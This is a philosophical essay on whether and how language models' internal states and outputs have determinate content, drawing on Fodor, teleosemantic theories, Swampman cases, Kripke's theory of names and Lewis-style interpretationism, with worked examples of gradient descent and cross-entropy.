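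In *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content* (2011), Nicholas Shea suggests that Carey can avoid Fodor's puzzle by rejecting Fodor's assumption that a psychological explanation of how someone acquires a new concept must show how it follows, by inference or something like it, from contents the person already had.

### One weight update

Neural networks provide a test of this assumption, because every step of their training is open to inspection. Imagine a tiny network that only has to choose whether "dog" or "cat" comes next in a text. On the words "It barked, so it must be a", its last layer has two activations, 1 and 0.5, and the weights that connect them to the output are 0.2 and −0.4. The network computes

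score = 0.2 × 1 + (−0.4) × 0.5 = 0

probability of "dog" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) = 0.5

The next word in the training text is "dog", so the ideal probability was 1 and the error is 0.5. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this simple case the change is a step size, here 0.4, times the error, times the activation that the weight multiplies:

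new first weight = 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4

new second weight = −0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.3

The score on the same text is now 0.25, and the probability of "dog" has risen to 0.56. The same principle applies to a large model, which has billions of weights in many layers. The software works backwards through the layers to find each weight's share of the error.

No step in this calculation involves a hypothesis about dogs. The word "dog" appears only as one of two possible outputs. The training software multiplies the activations in the same way whether or not they represent anything, and in an untrained network they presumably don't. This software is separate from the network, so the calculation isn't part of the network's own processing.

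One could still call each setting of the weights a hypothesis about which word comes next, which the training text tests. This keeps Fodor's first premise, that learning a concept means testing hypotheses, but gives up his second, that the learner must already have the concept to test them. Margolis and Laurence observe about people that the charge of circularity applies only if the learner explicitly represents the hypothesis. A hypothesis that exists only in the weights doesn't require the network to have the concept beforehand.

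*Fodor on concepts* (2013) defends Fodor on the more general ground that no learner can generalise from examples without a range of hypotheses to choose from. A network's design fixes that range by limiting which functions it can come to compute. But a function that a network could come to compute is not a concept that it already has. An untrained network may be one that could be trained to tell dogs from cats, but none of its states distinguishes them yet. Hardly anyone has denied this kind of innateness, if it counts as innateness at all.

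The example can therefore be read in two ways. On one reading, the network learns a concept without testing a hypothesis in Fodor's sense, so the first premise is false. On the other, the process is too mechanical to count as learning, and the network acquires concepts as a person might acquire them from surgery. Gradient descent has the first two marks of learning that Margolis and Laurence list, because the weights change in response to the text and engineers designed the procedure to do this. It is less clear whether it has the third. Training on text about dogs tends to produce a dog feature, so the contents of the text and the feature are related, but the procedure itself responds only to numbers.

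Neither reading makes the resulting concept innate, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. Gradient descent also solves the doorknob problem for networks without relying on Fodor's claim about what doorknobs are. Training on text about doorknobs leads to a doorknob feature because a network predicts such text better if it responds to what the passages have in common, and each update adjusts the weights to improve prediction. This process involves no inference from earlier concepts. Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that some neural networks develop new representations in this way, from resources that don't themselves represent anything.

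Fodor's argument better fits the case of a chatbot that gets a list of flurg and non-flurg cards in its prompt. The chatbot may write out guesses, such as that "flurg" means *green*, and check them against the list. Its weights don't change, and it can guess *green* only because it already has some representation of green.

### How representations form during training

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a small network that went from memorising answers to using a general method. They trained it on addition that starts again at 0 after 112, as hours start again after 12, using about 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network soon gave correct answers on the training pairs but poor ones on the rest. After thousands more passes over the same pairs, it became accurate on the others too.

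The researchers examined the trained network's internals and found that it represented numbers as positions on several circles and added them by rotation. This method had begun to form long before the sudden improvement, alongside the memorised answers, which the network later lost. So there was no single moment when the network learned the right rule. The memorised answers and the general method also agreed on every training pair, so the data alone didn't favour the method. Part of the reason the network ended up with the general method was that training penalised large weights, and the general method incurred a smaller penalty than the memorised answers.

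Language models are too large for such a complete analysis, but researchers can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Two studies from 2025 used crosscoders, sparse autoencoders trained on several checkpoints together so that researchers can follow one feature across them. Ge and colleagues, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features began to form around a particular point in training, after the model had learned simple word statistics, and that more complex features formed later. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found features that emerged, persisted or disappeared during training, and measured when features began to affect performance on grammatical tasks.

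These findings suggest that models gradually build features that weren't present in the initial weights. A feature that looks meaningful is poor evidence of this by itself, because Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that features from networks with random weights scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained ones. The causal measurements are therefore more informative, but they don't show that an entry keeps the same content from one checkpoint to the next, because the crosscoder matches states by their numerical patterns.

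### Teaching an ambiguous word

Suppose a teacher has a deck of 16 cards, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. She shows a learner the green circle and says it is flurg, then shows the nine cards that are neither green nor circles and says they aren't. The learner has seen ten of the 16 cards, but "flurg" could still mean either *green* or *circle*.

| Cards | Number | If "flurg" means *green* | If "flurg" means *circle* |
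|---|---|---|---|
| Green circle | 1 | Flurg | Flurg |
| Neither green nor a circle | 9 | Not flurg | Not flurg |
| Green but not a circle | 3 | Flurg | Not flurg |
| A circle but not green | 3 | Not flurg | Flurg |

Any one of the other six cards would separate these two meanings. But *green and a circle* and *green or a circle* also fit the first ten cards, as do 2^6, or 64, ways of sorting the whole deck in all. If the teacher adds that the green square is flurg and the red circle isn't, *green* is the only one of the four simple meanings left, but 16 ways of sorting the deck still fit. One of them counts every green card as flurg except the green star.

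Labelling all 16 cards leaves only one way to sort the deck, but "flurg" could still have more than one meaning. If every green card and no other happened to have a dot on its back, "flurg" could also mean *dotted*. A card from another deck could settle that, but no card could separate *three-sided figure* from *figure with three angles*, since every figure that fits one description fits the other. Fodor thought such pairs showed that learners must test hypotheses, because only the learner's hypothesis could explain why she learned one concept and not the other. Margolis and Laurence reply that the two concepts could differ as symbols or in their links with other concepts, and that a learner could acquire either one without any hypothesis.

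Learners rarely consider all 64 possibilities, because they already prefer some to others. In experiments that Laurence and Margolis describe, Barbara Landau and colleagues showed three-year-olds an unfamiliar U-shaped wooden object and called it "a dax". The children accepted another object as a dax 95 per cent of the time if it had the same shape, and only 60 per cent of the time if it had a different shape. By the age of five, children who heard "a daxy one" could go by texture rather than shape. The object was the same in both cases, so what the children took the word to mean depended partly on their preferences and on how the experimenter used the word.

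Neural networks also favour some rules over others. In "The keys are here", the verb could be agreeing with its subject or with the nearest noun, since "keys" is both. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the nearest noun is "cabinet", so the verb can only be agreeing with its subject. Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs stood next to each other still made the verb agree with the subject when many words came between them. No sentence in their training text had favoured the subject rule over the nearest-noun rule.

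### The same training with different results

Such preferences don't always lead to the same result. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same training examples but differed in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small added part. On new examples of the same kind, their accuracy was between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence has the same words as the first but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

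The experiment shows that copies trained on identical examples, with nearly identical scores, can respond very differently to new cases. But the copies don't divide neatly into those that learned *follows from* and those that learned *uses the same words as*, since even the best copy got a third of these pairs wrong and many were somewhere in between.

More varied training can reduce the differences. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that sentences with clauses embedded in the middle encouraged models to follow sentence structure instead of word order. But for some mixtures of training data, the rule a model learned still varied with its random starting point.

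Networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on the same kind of circular addition and found that small changes in their design or starting weights could change the method they learned. If two networks both add correctly, testing them on more sums won't reveal the difference, so researchers have to look at the activations. They then have to decide whether a difference in method is also a difference in content.

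### Cause, evidence or part of the content

The training text, the learning procedure and the random starting weights together produce the final weights, so learning is a cause of whatever contents a model's states have. Theories of content differ on whether it is more than a cause. Cowie, in *Mad Dog Nativism*, distinguishes historicist theories, on which the past helps to fix content, from counterfactual theories such as Fodor's, on which content depends on what would happen under various conditions. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a year of training, the two networks would have the same contents on Fodor's theory, as long as their present connections with the world were the same, but their contents could differ on a historicist theory.

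Even if training history is only a cause, it is useful evidence. If the training examples for "flurg" included green squares and red circles, and the model now labels both correctly, it has probably not learned to apply the word to circles. If the examples left out those cards, researchers can't tell from the training record which rule the model follows and have to test the trained model. More data would help here, because some cards are green or circular but not both. But more data wouldn't help researchers decide whether a text-only model's feature means *dog* or *text about dogs*, since every training example about dogs is also text about dogs.

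## Content fixed by training history or by use

The training examples alone can't settle whether a model's dog feature represents dogs or text about dogs. On teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its function, which it usually has because performing that function helped earlier states of the same kind to persist. For example, the function of hearts is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood and the noise didn't help. A diseased heart that can no longer pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Similarly, a state can have the function of carrying information about dogs but fail to do so, and theorists use this to explain error.

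### The frog and the fly

The usual test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its pond such things are mostly flies. A brain state, R, connects the frog's eye to its tongue. If someone throws a lead pellet past the frog, R occurs and the frog snaps at the pellet. Whether R misrepresents the pellet depends on what R means.

Ruth Millikan starts from the mechanism that uses R. She treats a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, in this case from the visual system to the mechanism that catches prey. The consumer's function is to feed the frog. When it did so in the past, R corresponded to food, and this correspondence explains why snapping fed the frog. R therefore means *frog food*. The theory also offers a solution to the distality problem, since R represents the food, which nourishes the frog, rather than the light the food reflects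 or its image on the retina, which do not.

Karen Neander bases the content of R on what the frog's eye can detect. Ancestral frogs' eyes responded to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that the frogs lacked. On her theory, R therefore means *something small, dark and moving*, and the frog has made no mistake about the pellet. It can still make other mistakes, since a frog with damage to part of its brain may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. To exclude the reflected light as the content of R, Neander needs an extra condition, which is that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

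Shea's theory applies to systems that reliably produce some outcome from a range of inputs, where evolution, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised the outcome. A state gets its content from the relation to the world that the system exploits to produce that outcome. The frog's outcome is a meal, which seems to favour a content close to the one Millikan's theory assigns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Shea's theory may then share a problem with Millikan's. An infected fly could make the frog ill, so R might have to mean *food that isn't infected*.

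Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't determine whether the frog's detector represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at either would then have brought past frogs exactly the same meals. We could describe the detector's function in either way, and if its content depends on which description we choose, the facts about selection don't determine it.

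Neander and Millikan can each reply that their theory assigns the frog's state a single content, but the two theories assign different ones. Nicholas Agar and Manolo Martínez have proposed further candidates. Bergman accepts that the state's content is indeterminate but considers this harmless, because he thinks it is like vagueness and doesn't extend to human beliefs.

| Philosopher | What R means | Is R wrong about the pellet? |
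|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
| Martínez | Something like *fly* | Yes |
| Bergman | No single one of these | No determinate answer |

All five could agree on every fact about the evolution of frogs and still disagree about which facts matter to content. A complete record of the past therefore wouldn't end the dispute, and neither would a complete training record.

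### When learning ends

Few human concepts evolved the way R did, so these theories also need functions that come from learning. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise his view, the state represents whatever it carried information about then. In Dretske's strict sense, a state carries information about something only if the probability of that thing is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. A teacher might correct a child until only dogs set off her "dog" symbol. If a fox later sets it off, she has made a mistake.

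Fodor also objected that the end of the learning period is arbitrary. People correct one another about birds and mushrooms all their lives, so no particular day separates learning from use. Suppose the child first applies her symbol to a fox on Tuesday. The symbol would mean *dog* if her learning ended on Monday, but *dog or fox* if it ended on Wednesday.

This problem seems to arise for language models too. A model's weights stop changing on a definite date, but pretraining, each stage of fine-tuning and any later fine-tuning by a customer each have an end date, and Dretske's proposal doesn't specify which one counts. His strict standard, which requires a probability of 1, also favours the conclusion that a model's features represent text rather than the world. Suppose that 10,000 training passages activate a dog feature, F. Of these, 7,000 truthfully describe real dogs, 2,900 are fiction,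 and 100 are about foxes that the writers took for dogs. When F is active, the probability that the passage is about a real dog is 0.7, but the probability that it describes something as a dog is 1, so F would represent the text.

Dretske later based content on the function of carrying information, rather than on information itself. He used ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets to illustrate a remaining difficulty. The magnets point the bacteria down towards the oxygen-free sediment they need, but someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into water where oxygen kills them. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate the sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

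In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature has determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearby signals could be what its state represents. Philosophers dispute whether this works. A network can learn new ways to detect dogs during training, such as when it first encounters text in another language. Once its weights are frozen, it can learn new ways only within a single prompt, and in a text-only model all of them depend on text.

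### Whether training is selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is the kind of selection process that teleosemantics requires, and compare it to artificial selection. The comparison is inexact because a breeder chooses among animals that differ by chance, whereas gradient descent calculates changes to a network, usually with no other networks to choose from.

Some theorists have a broader notion of selection that fits training better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Justin Garson's proposal that selection can occur when some things last longer than others, even if nothing reproduces. This would include brain connections that survive because they are useful. Shea likewise accepts learning from feedback as a source of functions. On these views, training can give a dog feature a function, since the feature persists partly because it improves the model's output.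 Later updates would tend to weaken it if it made the output worse.

Functions can also change. A penguin's flippers evolved from wings whose function was flight, but selection no longer preserves them for flying. Some theorists therefore hold that only recent selection determines function. On this view, a feature that formed in pretraining could acquire a new function if fine-tuning preserves it for a different reason.

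### Two routes from text to the world

In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how vectors computed from text alone could be about anything other than text. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens, which could include describing the world accurately. They suggest two ways a model could acquire such ultimate functions.

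Their main argument is based on preference fine-tuning. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. In a simplified example, the raters rank answers only by truthfulness. States that help the model answer truthfully then persist because they carry information about the world. The model may still output falsehoods, because a state can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform. Williams takes a similar view. Pretraining updates the model based on the probability it gave to the next word. In fine-tuning, raters reject some answers because of their meaning, so the model can acquire the task of producing appropriate and true responses.

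Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure. Models get most of their impressive abilities from pretraining, so it would be odd if only fine-tuning gave them meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system has impressive abilities is a separate question from whether its states have content. Some simple animals have states with content, and an impressive system could have none. A short stage of training could matter greatly to content if it introduced a new standard of success.

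They argue more tentatively that pretraining can be enough in limited domains. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network with a limited number of weights can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising wordings. They cite Othello-GPT, whose activations track the board and affect its predictions. In their view, these activations acquired the function of carrying information about the board because this improved the model's predictions.

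Neither argument aims to show that a state has exactly one content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about determinacy are misguided once one treats a theory of content as a scientific theory that explains how systems work. In a later post about the paper, they raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly "alien" and don't match human concepts.

### What people write, believe and check

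*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue instead that the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together). On this account, fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. It adds that a system could understand things without states directed at the world.

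A made-up case helps to show which conclusion the theory supports. Suppose that 100 training passages say how long a goldfish can remember things. Seventy repeat the myth that it is three seconds, and thirty correctly say that it is months. If a model gives the three-second answer a probability p and the other answer 1 − p, its average error on these passages, by the usual measure, is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

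Suppose that 70% of the training texts that answer a question repeat a myth and 30% give the true answer. A model's average error (cross-entropy, in nats) is lowest, at about 0.61, when it gives the myth a probability of 0.7. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.99 would have an error of about 3.23, and training would push it back towards the myth. Training therefore favours states that track what people write, so on a teleosemantic theory their function is to track what people write. Similarly, an internal state that helps the model predict text about dogs improves predictions about fictional dogs as much as about real ones.

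The content of F might be better described as "this passage is about dogs and is likely to continue as such passages do" than as "co-occurrence statistics". Such statistics summarise a whole body of text, whereas F is active on one passage. Under either description, the content is about text.

Othello-GPT is different because its training text contains no myths. The listed moves and the rules determine the board position, so a state that tracks the position never makes the predictions worse. But if someone recorded a real game wrongly, training would reward the network for predicting the recorded moves, so the state would track the position those moves lead to, not the one on the actual board.

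The theory gives a less obvious answer for preference fine-tuning. Suppose that two groups of raters judge the answers about goldfish.

| Source of feedback | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|
| The 100 passages | Three seconds, with a probability of 0.7 |
| Raters who know the facts | Months |
| Raters who believe the myth | Three seconds |

The fish have the same memory in all three cases. Training follows the raters' beliefs, and the facts matter only by affecting those beliefs. The frog's situation was different because a pellet wouldn't feed it, however much the pellet looked like food. On Millikan's theory, content depends on which correspondence explains past success. Agreement with the raters' beliefs explains why the model did well with both groups, while agreement with the facts explains its success with only one. On this point the theory supports *Do LLMs Really Represent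 the World?* over Coelho Mollo and Millière. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related criticism in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, that a model's selection history gets its connection with the world from human raters.

One could defend Coelho Mollo and Millière with Neander's extra condition by arguing that training favours agreement with the raters as a means of agreeing with the facts, just as selection favoured responding to light as a means of responding to flies. The company that runs the training may well intend this, but its intention doesn't make the ratings follow the facts when the raters are wrong. A better defence appeals to selection among models. If customers abandon models that give harmful false answers, and companies then build on the models that remain, truth affects which states persist in later models. This selection is real but slow, and it also favours whatever else keeps customers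 loyal.

Some feedback doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the answer, as when a computer runs a program that a model has written and checks the output. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe robot-control systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on a combination of images, language, the positions of the robot's parts and its movements. At least some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot bring about the right result, so here the theory more clearly supports contents about the world. Adding pictures is not enough by itself, because a model trained only to match pictures with captions succeeds whenever it finds the right caption.

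A feature F may go through several of these stages. It might persist in pretraining because it helps predict text, in fine-tuning because it helps please raters, and in later training because it helps complete tasks. If all the stages count toward F's function, F has several functions. If only the most recent counts, a short final stage of training could change what F means while hardly changing the weights. Teleosemantic theories differ on which stages count.

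### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that AI systems get their functions from how people design, deploy and use them, not from their training history. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its deployment function, even if it was trained only to predict tokens. The function of each part of the system is whatever it contributes to this overall function.

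One objection is that engineers usually don't know what the parts of a neural network do, so they can't intend the parts to do it. The paper answers with an analogy to Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and the minerals help it last by forming the plates, so forming them is the minerals' function. Similarly, if F helps a chatbot give correct answers by carrying information about dogs, then carrying this information is F's function.

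This account allows for error. If F becomes active on a question about a fox and the answer is wrong as a result, F has failed to perform its function. The account also fits the aims of interpretability researchers, who mostly want to explain how a model performs its current tasks and why it sometimes fails. It makes the goldfish case easier too, because if people use the model to find out about fish, its answer should be true, whatever the raters believed.

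An account that derives content from intentions can't explain where content originally comes from, because intentions already have content. It can still be applied to models, since their designers and users have intentions, but it makes the content of a model's states depend on people's minds, much as the meaning of a road sign does.

Theories that focus on use don't always assign contents about the world. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models the way philosophers of science treat scientific models. In his view, a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, a class constructed by the model's makers, and people mostly use the model to generate fictitious instances of that class. His account concerns the model as a whole, so features like F could still have other contents.

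### One model with two jobs

Suppose a veterinary clinic and a film studio rent the same model. The clinic uses it to advise owners, and the studio uses it to write scenes for a film about dogs. Both enter the same prompt, which includes the sentence "The dog has swallowed a battery." The weights are also the same, so F has the same value in both cases. F contributes by carrying information about a real dog for the clinic and about the script for the studio. By the definition of a deployment function, F has both functions.

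The natural response is that F means one thing in the clinic's use and another in the studio's. Each content could then be determinate, but F would have no determinate meaning in the model itself. Two requests could also have different contents although nothing in the computer running them differed.

The definition mentions designing, deploying and using without ranking them, so it doesn't give the designer's purpose priority over the customers' purposes. Giving it priority wouldn't choose between the two jobs anyway, because a company that sells a general-purpose model intends it for both. Both customers' copies of F do at least have the same training history.

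Even when the purpose is fixed, F could have more than one content. Suppose an owner tells the clinic about her dog, but the animal is a fox cub she has mistaken for a puppy. F is active and the advice is unsuitable. F has failed if its function is to track the animal, but it has succeeded if its function is to track the owner's message, in which case the mistake is hers. When F helps the clinic give good advice, it almost always tracks both, so Fodor's objection about the frog applies to use as well as to selection.

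### Two identical files

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the particles form an exact replica of him. This creature, Swampman, has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a standard teleosemantic theory its brain states have no functions and therefore no content. Davidson's friends would find its conversation as intelligent as his, but according to the theory it would have no beliefs about them or anything else.

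Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a version with two language models. Model A gets its weights from training, while model B gets exactly the same weights from a random number generator. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, this is as unlikely as guessing 128 billion coin tosses correctly. Given the same prompts and settings, the two models produce the same activations and the same text. Even so, they hold that A's states can be about the world while B's are about nothing. On their view, there would be no objective basis for calling any of B's outputs correct or incorrect.

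In the other version, B was pretrained but not fine-tuned, and reached A's final weights by luck. B could then have any content that A acquired in pretraining, but only A would have content that depends on fine-tuning. Fodor's theory ignores history, so it would treat A and B alike in the same surroundings. On the deployment account, B's states would acquire content as soon as someone used the file.

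Defenders of teleosemantics have two main replies to Swampman. Millikan and Neander argue that our intuition about the case is mistaken. Water's hidden nature makes water without H2O impossible, though in 1700 it was natural to think otherwise. The hidden nature of thought might likewise be a kind of history. David Papineau argues that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute it. Critics respond that a theory that reduces thought to selection implies that thought without selection is impossible.

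As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman would at first lack settled content, but holds that it could acquire some by interacting with its environment and learning from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, and think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give B's states functions. But B already produces the preferred answers as often as A does, so further training of the same kind might hardly change its weights. Its states could then acquire content while the network worked almost exactly as before.

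A historical theory can still make content determinate, because the past is a matter of fact and could fix what A's states mean even if nobody had recorded it. But a researcher who had only the two files could not discover which one had states with content by studying their weights and activations, and she would predict the same behaviour from both. The difference in history does explain why the numbers work so well. Training accounts for the match between A's features and the things people write about, while in B's case the match is a coincidence.

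### Words inherited from their writers

The difference between training and chance also matters to what a model's words mean. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch points out that if a random letter generator happened to produce "Kripke was a philosopher", the letters wouldn't be an English sentence. He uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names to argue that a trained model's output is different. On that theory, a name refers to someone because speakers passed it along in a chain that leads back to the person who was given the name. A speaker at the end of the chain may know almost nothing about that person. Koch argues that training can extend the chain to a model, which gets its names from writers who used them to refer. He applies the argument to many general terms as well, and concludes that a model's words can refer even if the model fails a test like the one that Bender and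 Koller's octopus fails.

Grindrod also recommends starting from theories of language instead of theories of mind. A model's outputs might then have meaning even if its internal states have none. He considers Gareth Evans's account of how communities use names, and Millikan's theory, which covers words as well as mental states. For Millikan, people keep reproducing the word "dog" because it helps them communicate about dogs. One can see a model's use of the word as another of these reproductions.

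Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an output has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. Kripke's own theory lends some support to the requirement. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new use of the name, because he doesn't intend to refer to the emperor. Koch replies that reference doesn't require any intention that models couldn't have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deferring to other speakers can take the place of intentions.

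Kripke's example of someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" shows that something must distinguish continuing a use of a name from starting a new one. For people, an intention does this. For a model, the distinguishing fact could be that training shaped its use of "Napoleon" to match that of earlier writers. This seems a reasonable way to extend Kripke's theory, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it leaves out what gave the original words their meaning.

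Even if Koch and Grindrod are right, inherited meaning wouldn't give the model's own states determinate content. Koch assumes for his argument that models have no mental states, at least in the sense that people do. A printing press can print the word "dog" with its ordinary meaning, although no part of the press is about dogs. F also isn't a copy of any one word, since it may respond to many expressions with different meanings.

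Coelho Mollo and Millière extend a kind of inheritance to a model's internal states. They see a model as another link in the chain that lets people think about things they have never been near, such as enriched uranium. But they hold that this chain isn't enough without a suitable history of selection, so the question about the raters' beliefs arises again.

One could instead try to derive F's content from the words it makes more likely. If F raises the probability of "dog" in the right places, perhaps it means what "dog" means. But the right places could be those where there is a dog or those where a writer would use the word, and the inherited meaning of "dog" doesn't determine which.

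## Beliefs and goals fixed by the best interpretation of behaviour

Causal and historical theories try to explain what a single state, such as the dog feature F, means. Interpretationists start from the whole system and hold that it has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour, so F matters only through what it makes the model do. Philosophers developed this view for people, starting partly from the problem of translating an unknown language.

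### Translating from scratch

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a villager says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit". But she can't point at a rabbit without pointing at parts of it. She could point at the ear and then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the villager says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal. However, she has also had to translate the villager's word for "same". If that word means "part of the same animal as", the villager would say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part.

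Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the villagers are disposed to say, and that nothing would then make one of them the correct one. He thought that the physical facts, including people's dispositions to speak, were all the facts there are, so if two translations fit those facts equally well, there is no further fact about meaning to settle which is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this conclusion sceptical because it implies that sentences don't have unique meanings. Quine applied the same reasoning to his neighbours' English.

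Donald Davidson pointed out that an interpreter who doesn't know what speakers mean doesn't know in any detail what they believe either. For example, a yawl is a boat similar to a ketch, but with its rear mast further back. If a man watches a ketch sail past and admires "that yawl", he may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" to mean a ketch. In Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the interpreter therefore has to work out beliefs and meanings together. To get started, she follows a principle of charity and assumes that the speaker is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs.

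McGinn (1986) objects in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that charity can't be a requirement of all interpretation. If it were, anyone with beliefs would have to be mostly right, and doubts about whether the external world exists could never arise. He thinks it absurd to dismiss those doubts so easily.

### How a desire can make up for a belief

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asked how to work out a person's desires as well as his beliefs. He imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl but nothing about his mind. Under one of Lewis's principles, she should choose beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational, so that he does what would best serve his desires if his beliefs were true.

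This principle alone allows too many interpretations. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella when he leaves the house. Decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, evaluates an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Two very different interpretations of Karl's behaviour give the same totals.

| | Interpretation A | Interpretation B |
|---|---|---|
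| Probability of rain, according to Karl | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value to Karl of rain with an umbrella | 10 | 2.5 |
| Value of rain without one | 0 | 0 |
| Value of dry weather with an umbrella | 4 | 16 |
| Value of dry weather without one | 6 | 24 |
| Total for taking the umbrella | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 16 = 5.2 |
| Total for leaving it | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 |

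On interpretation A, Karl thinks rain is unlikely but cares a lot about staying dry if it comes. On interpretation B, he expects rain but cares much less about getting wet. Compared with A, he assigns rain four times the probability on B, and the values of rainy outcomes are divided by four. He assigns dry weather a quarter of the probability, and the values of dry outcomes are multiplied by four. These changes cancel out, so both interpretations predict the same choices whenever the outcome depends on whether it rains, and watching more of those choices won't show which is correct. Computer scientists have proved related results about inferring goals from behaviour.

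The other constraints are meant to exclude interpretations like B. Under Lewis's version of charity, we should interpret Karl as believing and wanting roughly what we would if we had lived his life. If Karl has just seen a clear sky and a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain, A is the better interpretation.

Other odd interpretations differ from the sensible one only in cases that haven't come up. Karl's morning habits fit a desire for coffee, but they also fit a desire for coffee until 2040 and tea after that. Lewis later proposed that interpreters should prefer natural contents, which group together things that are really alike. Simplicity also counts against the odd interpretation, since a lasting desire for coffee can explain the same mornings without a special clause about dates.

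Philosophers disagree about what to say if two interpretations survive every constraint. Lewis thought that two perfect but conflicting solutions would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. But he allowed that beliefs could be indeterminate where no solution was perfect and several compromises were equally good. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis's theory and attributes many of the usual objections to misunderstandings of it.

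Daniel Dennett accepted more indeterminacy than Davidson did. In his approach, the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If two interpretations predict a person's behaviour about equally well but get different predictions wrong, he thought no deeper fact could make one of them right. Davidson accepted some indeterminacy, but compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers record the same facts.

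### Applying the view to a chatbot

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an explanation by whether it predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground fails because nobody can say in advance when the apple will have that desire. A friend's desire for coffee explains her behaviour well because it lets us predict that she will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow. An explanation in terms of atomic physics would be more accurate but far too difficult to use.

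Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the chatbot answers that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The chatbot's weights fully explain these answers, but nobody could use the weights to predict them quickly. Anyone can predict them by assuming that the chatbot believes what the user said. The same method works for some claims the chatbot makes up. If it adds without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the chatbot contradicted itself in answer to every question on every subject, attributing beliefs to it would not explain its answers, and interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

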